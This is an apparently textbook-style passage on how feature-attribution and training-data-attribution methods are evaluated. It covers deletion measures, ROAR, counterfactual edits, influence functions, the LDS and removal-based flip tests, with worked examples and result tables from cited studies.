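Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. If p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x, then

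comprehensiveness = the average over q of [p(x) − p(x without its top q per cent of words)]

sufficiency = the average over q of [p(x) − p(the top q per cent of words alone)]

with q usually ranging from 1 or 5 per cent to 50 per cent. DeYoung and colleagues considered these reasonable measures but called the measurement of faithfulness "ripe for additional research".

Suppose a model classifies a five-word review by adding up the contributions of its words, which are 3.0, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The model predicts "positive" because the sum, 2.5, is above zero. One attribution method ranks the words from largest contribution to smallest. Deleting its top word lowers the sum to −0.5, so the prediction flips after one deletion. Another method ranks the word worth 1.0 first, then 0.5, then 3.0. Deleting words in that order lowers the sum to 1.5, then 1.0, then −2.0, so the prediction flips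 after three deletions.

Now suppose the model adds a constant of 4 to every sum because most of the reviews in its training data were positive. The total becomes 6.5. Deleting all three words that favour "positive" still leaves 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, so no order of deletion can flip the prediction. Both methods therefore get the worst possible result, although each word contributes the same amount as before.

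The table compares the two rankings when the model converts its sum s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The average fall in probability over the first three deletions is a simple form of comprehensiveness.

| | Strongest word first | Strongest word third |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted before a flip | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Words deleted before a flip, with the constant | never flips | never flips |
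| Average fall in probability, with the constant | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With the constant, comprehensiveness still gives the better ranking the higher score, but its values shrink to about a tenth. Both kinds of measure depend on the model's confidence as well as the ranking. They can compare two attribution methods on the same model and texts, but a lower average on a second model may only mean the second model is more confident.

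Sufficiency can be negative. Without the constant, keeping only the word worth 3.0 raises the sum from 2.5 to 3.0 and the probability from 0.92 to 0.95, because the two words that counted against "positive" are gone.

### How often the measures recognise real scores

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) noticed in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that such measures can contradict each other. They ranked the explanations from four attribution methods for a review that began "A cop story". LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on altered copies of the text, came first by the fraction of the text removed before the prediction flipped and last by sufficiency.

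To find out which measures to trust, the researchers built 8,000 pairs of explanations for each dataset and model. One explanation in each pair came from a real attribution method, and the other consisted of random scores. They then calculated the percentage of pairs in which each measure rated the real one higher. The table shows this percentage, averaged over three datasets, and how many times each measure has to run the model per text.

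| Measure | BERT | Small convolutional network | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-word flip | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were the most reliable of these four measures and needed few runs. Two other measures, based on correlations between scores and probabilities, were nearly as reliable in some cases but needed 87 runs per text on average.

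The figures for the top-word measure look far worse than the 50 per cent that guessing would give because most pairs tie, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. Ties are common because the measure can only record a flip or no flip for a single text, and deleting one word rarely causes a flip. The fraction removed before a flip has a milder form of the same problem. As in the example with the constant, a flip is less likely when the model would predict the same class for an empty text.

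Telling real scores from random ones is also a weak test of a measure. Researchers normally use these measures to decide which of two real attribution methods is better, and a measure could pass the test but still do that poorly. The test also assumes that the real scores describe the model better than random ones do, and experiments on images cast some doubt on that.

### Unnatural inputs

A photo with squares of random colour, or a review with half its words missing, is unlike the model's training data, so the prediction may flip because the input is strange rather than because it has lost important evidence.

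In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photos fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photos. The first network failed mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

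Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the problem differently. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence drops, the cause is clear, because someone replaced part of the input. But training never taught the model how to respond to the replacement. Suppose BERT learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then swaps each word for a special mask symbol. Every score now depends on the model's prediction for the mask alone. The training data contained no masks, so that prediction depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights, while readers expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

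### Retraining on altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Using the attribution method, they score the pixels of every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring fraction with the average colour. They then train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A better attribution method should lead to lower accuracy.

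Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features were informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made this order look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

Under ROAR, rankings by gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) all did worse than a random order on three large photo collections. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. Two methods clearly beat the random order: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over several noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies. If ordinary attribution methods can do worse than random scores, the assumption behind Chan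 and colleagues' comparison may not always hold, though their experiments used text and different methods.

ROAR tests a new network rather than the one whose behaviour the scores describe. If two regions of an image contain the same information, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged even if the original network relied on it. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results only for the small photos of CIFAR-10, because repeating the test on ImageNet would have required too many training runs.

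In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found a more basic weakness in ROAR. They blurred the maps of pixel scores before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant meant to prevent the shape of the removed area from revealing the class.

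The cause seems to be that blurred maps remove compact patches, whereas sharp ones remove scattered pixels that a network can fill in from their neighbours. Song and colleagues removed half of each photo in a bird dataset without using any attribution. A retrained network still reached 71 per cent accuracy when they removed random pixels, but 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' photos, so compactness may account for part of the two methods' success.

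Song and colleagues also give a small example without images. Each input consists of two coin tosses, and the label is the result of the first. Some models rely on the first toss and others on the second. An accurate attribution method selects whichever toss the model uses. A rule that always selects the first toss contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR result because removing the first toss always destroys information about the label, while the accurate method sometimes removes the second. ROAR therefore favours scores that identify what is informative in the data, which may differ from what a particular model uses.

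### Masked training and realistic replacements

Hase and colleagues trained the same model differently. For each training text, they added a masked copy that had the same label but kept only a random 5 to 50 per cent of the words, so the model had seen masked texts during training. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, while accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

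Masked training also changed the measures. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Comprehensiveness was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models with masked training. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs push a model's confidence to an extreme more easily, which makes explanations of ordinary models look better than they should.

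This works only for someone who can train the model. A researcher who wants to explain a model already in use would end up explaining a different one. Hase and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random starting weights.

Another reply is to replace the missing words with plausible ones. A language model generates words that fit the gap, and the researcher averages the classifier's predictions over them. Hase and colleagues compared this with four simpler methods, using ordinary BERT models and its successor RoBERTa. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random and measured the classifiers' accuracy, assuming that accuracy falls less when the altered text is more like the model's training data. Using the mask symbol and making the model ignore the missing words worked best. Deleting the words or replacing them with zeros worked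 less well, and accuracy with the plausible replacements was often more than 10 points below that of the best method.

Plausible replacement words can introduce new evidence. In "the film was ___", the gap might receive "dull" where the original had "superb". A classifier that then answers "negative" has read the new sentence correctly, yet its answer counts as wrong. The lower accuracy may therefore come from changes in meaning, in which case it is weak evidence about how natural the texts are. Either way, a flip caused by a realistic replacement depends on both the word removed and the word inserted.

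### Searching for a high score

All four text measures need only the model, the text and the ranking, so an attribution method can calculate its own result. Zhou and Shah (2022) therefore conclude in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that, if a high value means a good explanation, one could search for the ranking with the highest value instead of using attribution methods.

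For the top-word flip rate, no search is necessary. Occlusion scores each word by how much the predicted class's probability falls when someone deletes that word alone. With two classes, its top word is the one whose deletion is most likely to take the probability below one half, so if any single deletion can flip the prediction, this one will. (With three or more classes there are exceptions, because a smaller fall in the first class may come with a larger rise in the second.)

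For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, Zhou and Shah used beam search to order the words. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising choices, tries each remaining word in second place, and so on. A 19-word sentence, the average in their data, has more than 100 quadrillion possible orders, but the search took about four seconds, slightly less than LIME. The table shows results for a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews.

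| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top-word flip rate (%) | Removed before a flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0 | 36.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9 | 39.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4 | 40.6 |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 72.3 |

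The search did best on the two measures it optimised and on one it did not optimise, the fraction removed before a flip. Occlusion had the best top-word flip rate but came behind three other attribution methods on the fraction removed, so two flip measures can rank methods differently. Redundancy is a probable reason. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of the three adjectives changes the prediction little, so occlusion gives them all low scores. Single ablation has the same weakness when two filters do the same work.

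The top-word measure is uninformative mainly for single texts, despite Chan and colleagues' low figure for it. The table shows that over a whole test set, it separated every attribution method from random scores by a wide margin.

Optimising a measure often makes it unreliable, because the search exploits loopholes. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's results worsened slightly faster than those of other methods but mostly stayed better. They also trained models on reviews with random labels, inserting words such as "excellent" or "terrible" to match each label, so that an accurate model had to rely on the inserted words. The search always ranked these words at the top, as did LIME and occlusion.

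It did less well at finding words that the researchers had replaced instead of inserted, such as "the" in place of "a". Of its top words, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 65 per cent for SHAP. A text of the other class would contain "a", so deleting "the" does not produce one, and measures based on deletion can miss this kind of evidence.

Zhou and Shah recommend that practitioners use the search. Their argument also weakens the measures as tests, because if a method can reach a high value by trying many rankings, that value is weak evidence of insight into the model. Hase and colleagues' results support this. They allowed most methods about 1,000 runs of the model for each explanation. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one gave better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, although LIME did better on comprehensiveness in 7 of 10.

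Mislabel detection doesn't have this problem, because researchers know which labels they changed and don't give the attribution method that information. Zhou and Shah's inserted words also give researchers a known correct answer, but only for specially trained models. For other models, Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks, such as finding out that a model relies on a misleading pattern.

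### Replacing words to reach another answer

Replacing a word can sometimes flip a prediction when deletion can't, because deletion only removes evidence. In the five-word example with the constant of 4, no deletion flips the prediction, but replacing the word worth 3.0 with one worth −4.0 changes the sum from 6.5 to −0.5. The choice of word still matters, since putting the same new word in place of the one worth 1.0 leaves the sum at 1.5 and doesn't flip the prediction.

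In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a system that makes such replacements. They first trained T5, which can fill gaps in text, to restore missing words when given the rest of the text and its label. They removed the words with the largest gradients, so that T5 was trained to restore words that mattered to the classifier. To explain a prediction, the system again removes the words with the largest gradients, has T5 fill the gaps given a different label, and checks whether the new text flips the prediction. It searches for the smallest share of the text it needs to remove.

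The table shows how often the edits flipped the prediction on three tasks, and how large the edits were. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, as a percentage of the original length. The last two columns are for versions in which T5 learned from randomly placed gaps.

| Task | Flipped (%) | Edit size (%) | Flipped, random gaps (%) | Edit size, random gaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
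| Film reviews | 100 | 17.3 | 100 | 25.7 |
| Newsgroup messages | 99.2 | 26.1 | 96.8 | 37.8 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5 | 33.1 | 79.9 | 44.0 |

Edit size is more informative than the share of predictions flipped, because a strong text generator can flip most predictions somehow. Even without special training, T5 flipped the predictions for 99.5 per cent of the film reviews, but it changed 36 per cent of the text to do so. The smaller edits show that gradients helped to choose useful gaps for training. Ross and colleagues compared gradients only with random choice, so the experiment doesn't show how gradients rank against other attribution methods.

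The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs. However, each edit to a film review took about 15 seconds, and the search does not guarantee the smallest possible edit. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues compared the system's edits with edits that people had made to reverse the sentiment. Both changed a similar amount of text, but on average the system changed only 30 per cent of the words that people had changed. Several quite different small edits can flip the same prediction, so a word outside one edit may still have contributed to it.

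The edits revealed that the classifier used ratings in the text as a shortcut. In one enthusiastic review, the system changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the prediction became "negative". Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed at most 5 per cent of a review. The system removed or inserted ratings, among other items, far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. Finding such a shortcut helps someone debug the classifier, even if the edits are not the smallest possible.

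### Flips in written answers

Every text experiment above used a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Serrano and Smith warn that flips are probably too coarse a signal for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input might alter the output. The same applies to chatbots, since deleting a word from a question could change the reply from "Yes, it is" to "Yes, that's right" without changing the answer.

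Researchers can sort written answers into classes and count flips from one class to another, as Alam did with fair and unfair answers. But some answers may fit no class, as happened when he switched off attention heads. Deleting words from a question could also produce a confused answer, and the result would depend on whether that counts as a flip.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually states the answer already. This is why final-answer scores were a poor guide to pruning in two of Mishra's models. For the same reason, the words of a question could appear unimportant if researchers delete them but leave the model's written reasoning in place. To find out what the model needed from the question, researchers would have to let it write its reasoning again after each deletion.

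## Removing training data until the prediction flips

Data attribution also has a flip test. An engineer deletes emails from the training data, rather than words from the email being classified, then retrains the spam filter and checks whether it now puts that email in the other class. This test requires scores for how much each training example supports that prediction, whereas mislabel detection can rely on self-influence.

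### Predicted and actual flips

Suppose the filter classifies an email as spam with a margin of 1.0, meaning that its score for "spam" is 1.0 higher than its score for "not spam". The prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. The four training emails that most support the prediction have attribution scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If removing several emails lowers the margin by the sum of their scores, removing them in that order leaves a margin of 0.5 after one email, 0.1 after two and −0.2 after three. The method therefore predicts a flip after three removals.

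Retraining without those three emails might still leave a margin of 0.3, because the filter can learn the same pattern from other emails. There might also be a smaller set that flips the prediction. If the emails that scored 0.3 and 0.2 are near-copies, removing either one changes little, but removing both might lower the margin by 1.1, which would be enough.

A flip after retraining proves that removing the chosen training examples is enough to change the prediction, but a smaller set might also work. If the prediction doesn't flip, a different set of the same size might still flip it. There are far too many possible sets to try them all.

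### Image classifiers

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) ran this test on CIFAR-10. To compute the scores, they trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photos. For each test photo, they fitted a regression with one weight per training photo to predict the margin based on which photos the network was trained on.

For each of 300 test photos, the researchers removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training photos with the highest weights and retrained several networks at each size. They used the results to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, then added a fifth to that number to be safe. For over 90 per cent of the test photos, networks retrained without that many of the highest-weighted training photos misclassified the test photo on average.

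For about half of the test photos, the set contained at most 250 training photos (0.5 per cent of the data). For a fifth, it contained fewer than 40. Removing photos at random had far less effect, and networks trained on a random half of the training photos still reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search with rankings by influence functions, TracIn and the similarity of the photos' internal representations. The best of these needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions. However, the regression weights came from hundreds of thousands of retrained networks, while the other rankings needed very few. The comparison therefore shows how good a ranking can be, but not which method is best for a given amount of computation.

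The regression also predicted the size of the effects well. Across sets of 10 to 1,280 photos chosen in five ways, predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96. Mixing such different set sizes makes a high correlation easier to reach, but this was still a real test because the regression was fitted only to random halves of the training data.

### Text classifiers

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) wanted to help people contest automated decisions. For example, a student given a poor grade by an essay-marking system could argue that the few training essays responsible for the grade were mislabelled.

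They used logistic regression, for which influence functions are fairly accurate, and estimated each training text's effect on the predicted probability for one test text. Their simple method adds up the largest effects until the total is enough to flip the prediction. An iterative version then estimates the model's parameters without those texts, recomputes the effects and looks for a smaller set within the same texts. The table shows results for models that used BERT's representations of the texts. The last two columns give results for the iterative version, as percentages of all test texts.

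| Task | Average set size, simple | Average set size, iterative | Set found (%) | Flipped after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 484 | 303 | 79 | 72 |
| Essay grades | 484 | 135 | 9 | 8 |
| Emotions | 524 | 327 | 83 | 71 |
| Hate speech | 546 | 239 | 53 | 44 |
| Tweet sentiment | 858 | 569 | 90 | 68 |

The iterative sets were much smaller, so the first estimates had included many texts that didn't need to be removed. Even so, about a quarter of the sets for tweets failed to flip the prediction. The estimates were more reliable for models that used word counts, and every set found for those models on film reviews flipped the prediction.

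The method rarely found a set for essays, a task Yang and colleagues describe as more complex. Class balance may also matter. Only the top tenth of essays counted as an "A", so a model trained without many of the other essays may still predict "not A". The constant in the earlier word-deletion example prevented flips in a similar way.

In one case, removing a single training text flipped the prediction. The model had classified a favourable film review as negative because of a hostile training review that also mentioned sex and drugs, which is a good reason to overturn the prediction. However, Yang and colleagues note that several different sets of training data may each flip the same prediction, just as several different edits to a text can.

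### Leave-one-out correlation and LDS

A flip test shows only whether removing a given set of examples flips the prediction. Two other tests compare attribution scores with the exact outputs of retrained models.

For leave-one-out correlation, researchers compute the leave-one-out effect of each training example i on the output for a test example z:

Δᵢ = f(z; all examples) − f(z; all examples except i)

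Here f(z; S) is the output for z, such as its margin, after training on S. The leave-one-out correlation is the correlation between the scores and these effects across training examples. *dattri* uses Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, but some studies use rank correlation.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. Researchers draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. If τᵢ is the score of training example i for the test example z, then

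LDS(z) = the rank correlation, over j = 1 to m, between f(z; Sⱼ) and the sum of τᵢ over all i in Sⱼ

They then average this over many test examples.

The four emails, A, B, C and D, have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. For the subsets AB, AC, BD and CD, the summed scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the retrained filters' margins are 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, only AB and AC are in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

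Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8, because the order stays the same. But the method would predict a flip after one removal instead of three, so a high LDS does not guarantee accurate predictions of flips. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found this problem in two leading methods, whose predicted changes in loss had the wrong order of magnitude.

A method can also do well on one of these correlations and badly on the other. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports an LDS of 0.49 for its method on a small digit classifier, but a leave-one-out correlation of 0.022. Randomness in training is a likely reason for the difference.

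### Why the effect of one example is hard to measure

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose removing one email lowers the margin by 0.01 on average, while the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we average the margin over T runs with the email and T runs without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/T). Reducing this to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs of each kind. Removing 100 such emails together would lower the margin by 1.0 if their effects added up, and we could detect a change that large with a single pair of runs.

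In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in small networks trained on 150 digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photos. They trained ten networks with each training image and ten without it, then tested whether the loss on each test image differed by more than chance. When the initial weights varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photos, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the order of the data varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. A few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

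Averaging over runs can hide changes in how much predictions vary. In a small regression example from *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions differ much more between runs. That point would get a low score for its average effect, although removing it could decide whether the prediction flips in a particular run.

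Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Their method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole training run to calculate how the final output would respond to a small change in the weight given to each training example. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B, but this comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they aim to predict an average over many runs.

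MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, since it extrapolates from small changes. That matters for flip tests that need large removals.

### What influence functions estimate instead

Influence functions match leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression but often poorly for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the mismatch in neural networks is mostly because the two methods estimate different quantities.

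Bae and colleagues found that three differences explained most of the mismatch between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining. First, retraining starts again from the initial weights, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished model. Second, the constant that practitioners add to the Hessian penalises large moves. Third, engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining can change the model in ways unrelated to the removed example. Approximating the model's response as linear and inverting the Hessian only roughly mattered much less.

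They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the finished parameters θˢ, it finds the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × the sum over training examples i of D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

In this formula, f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i. The function D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between them. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The PBRF describes a model that does worse on z but otherwise changes as little as possible.

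The table shows how well influence estimates for networks trained on MNIST correlated with the change in test loss under each definition of removal.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training of the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
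| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so chance could explain many of the values in the first two columns, but not those in the last. They conclude that influence functions approximate the PBRF accurately, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

The correlations are high partly because the PBRF includes the same assumptions as the influence function. They show that the calculation is accurate, but not that it answers the user's question. A student who contests a grade wants to know what a system trained without certain essays would have decided, and the PBRF may give a different answer from retraining.

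*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) nevertheless applied the idea to language models, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a classical way to avoid the original method's unrealistic assumptions.

### When scores do not add up

Leave-one-out effects can give the wrong set of training data to remove, even when they are calculated exactly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved this for ordinary linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*.

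Suppose the data contains c copies of the same example, each with leverage h. Then

effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, this is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16. If removing one copy changes the prediction by 0.05, the four individual effects add up to 0.2, but removing all four copies together changes the prediction by 0.8. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. A method that ranks examples by their individual effects may miss such a group, although removing it would flip the prediction.

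Removing two examples can also change a prediction less than removing only one of them, even when each supports the prediction on its own. Removing the first changes the model, and removing the second then pushes the prediction back.

Cancellation can often be dealt with by removing the top example, then refitting the model and rescoring the rest before each further removal. In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, this method found sets with greater influence than a single ranking did. It can still fail with copies, because no copy looks important until most of the others are gone. Rescoring worked for the two redundant filters in the pruning example only because there was nothing better to remove first.

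Hu and colleagues also question the LDS, since a method might score well by fitting the assumption that effects add up. The choice of subsets makes this problem easy to miss. If each subset contains a random half of the data, only about one subset in 16 lacks all four copies. A flip test is more likely to remove the copies together, because they have the same score and so are next to each other in the ranking.

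Adding up scores can also fail as a way to choose which training data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) selected 500 to 5,000 images by summed influence and trained a small network on them. The network did worse than one trained on randomly selected images, because the selection left out whole classes.

### Two votes that change a leaderboard

Removal tests work best when refitting takes little time and has no random element. Leaderboards of language models meet both conditions. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each language model i a strength θᵢ such that

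probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is a form of logistic regression, with votes as its training examples.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, dropped the votes that supported the gap most, and refitted the leaderboard. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, dropping two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes.

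Huang and colleagues confirmed each of these flips by refitting. Their method can miss other flips, so a leaderboard may still be fragile even if it finds none. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) gives examples of such approximations failing on naturally occurring data.

The two votes were the worst possible pair to remove, and random removals would almost never include both. The result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, but it doesn't mean the rest of the ranking is arbitrary.

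### Settings can matter as much as the method

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of common data attribution methods and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. For one version of influence functions, raising the constant added to the Hessian from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. According to Bae and colleagues, this constant also changes what the influence function estimates.

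The best settings depended on the dataset and model. Computing scores after five passes through the data worked best for a digit classifier but poorly for a network that classified photos. The effect of one setting also depended on others. Earlier experiments had suggested that TRAK gets worse when it compresses gradients less, even though less compression preserves more information. Wang and colleagues found that less compression helped once they had also adjusted the constant.

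A published difference between two methods may therefore reflect how carefully researchers tuned each one. Tuning by LDS requires retrained models, and someone who chose attribution to avoid retraining may not have them. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the constant without retraining, but it doesn't cover the other settings.

### Cost and directness

Park and colleagues regard mislabel detection as a useful proxy but warn that its results may depend too much on the details of the task. Bae and colleagues say that researchers often used it because influence functions matched retraining so poorly. The table compares mislabel detection with the tests that use retraining.

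| Test | Models to train | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabel detection | One, on data with planted errors | Whether wrong labels rank high |
| Leave-one-out correlation | One per removed example, times the number of repeats | The effects of single removals |
| LDS | Usually 100 to 500, on random subsets | The order of outputs across subsets |
| Flip test | Several per prediction and attribution method | Whether removing a chosen set changes the decision |

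Mislabel detection takes the least computation, but only retraining directly measures how an example affects other predictions. Researchers can reuse the models trained for leave-one-out correlation or LDS to grade any number of attribution methods, and dattri supplies 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two classifiers that recognize digits. For a flip test, researchers must train new models for each method, because the examples to remove differ between methods.

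With language models, researchers often limit the computation by retraining only the last stage. Ilyas and Engstrom, for instance, removed examples from the data used to teach the pretrained Gemma-2B model to follow instructions. They measured the effects of those examples, but not of the much larger collection of text used for pretraining.

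## Data attribution methods scored on several tasks

An attribution method that does best on one task may do badly on another, so some benchmarks test the same methods on several. The results differ for four main reasons. The scores may measure effects on different things, such as an example's own loss or a model's accuracy on new data. One task may depend on the top of the ranking and another on the bottom. The tasks may involve different faults, such as wrong labels or garbled features. The models may also differ, even when the method is the same.

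### Eleven methods on four tasks

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven data valuation methods in *OpenDataVal*. They used nine datasets of tables, texts and photos, with 1,000 training examples from each. The model was usually logistic regression, and they repeated each experiment 50 times.

Two of the tasks involved finding faulty examples. The researchers either changed the labels of 5 to 20 per cent of the examples or added random noise to their features. They then used k-means clustering to split the examples into high-value and low-value groups, flagged the low-value group, and scored the results using F1.

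The other two tasks measured accuracy on new data, with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. In one, the researchers removed the highest-valued examples first and retrained the model as they went. Accuracy should fall quickly if those examples were the most helpful. In the other, they started with no training data and added the lowest-valued examples first, so accuracy should stay low for as long as possible.

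The table compares eight of the methods with random values.

| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy features | Removing the most helpful | Adding the least helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |
| AME | no better | no better | much better | better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
| DVRL | better | no better | better | much better |
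| Data Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| KNN-Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |
| "InfluenceFunction" | no better | no better | better | better |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that no method is best at every task and that users should choose one for their own task, but Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley did at least fairly well at all four tasks. Data Shapley was among the slowest methods and KNN-Shapley among the fastest, but KNN-Shapley's values describe a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than the logistic regression.

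For the "InfluenceFunction" method, Jiang and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a random 700 of the 1,000 examples. An example's value was the average accuracy of the models whose training data included it minus the average accuracy of the rest. This method does not use Koh and Liang's gradient formula, so its failure to find faults is not evidence against that formula.

Noise may explain part of that failure. The researchers measured accuracy on only 100 validation examples. If accuracy varied by 3 percentage points between subsets, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is probably more than a single example contributes. Leave-one-out has a related problem because removing one of 1,000 examples will often leave all 100 predictions unchanged, so that example gets a value of exactly zero.

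### Opposite ends of the ranking

Data-OOB ("out of bag") trains many models, each on examples drawn at random with replacement. Each model's sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples. An example's value is the share of models trained without it that predict its label correctly. With 1,000 models, about 370 are trained without any given email in a spam dataset. If only 37 of those predict the email's label, its value is 0.1 and the label is probably wrong.

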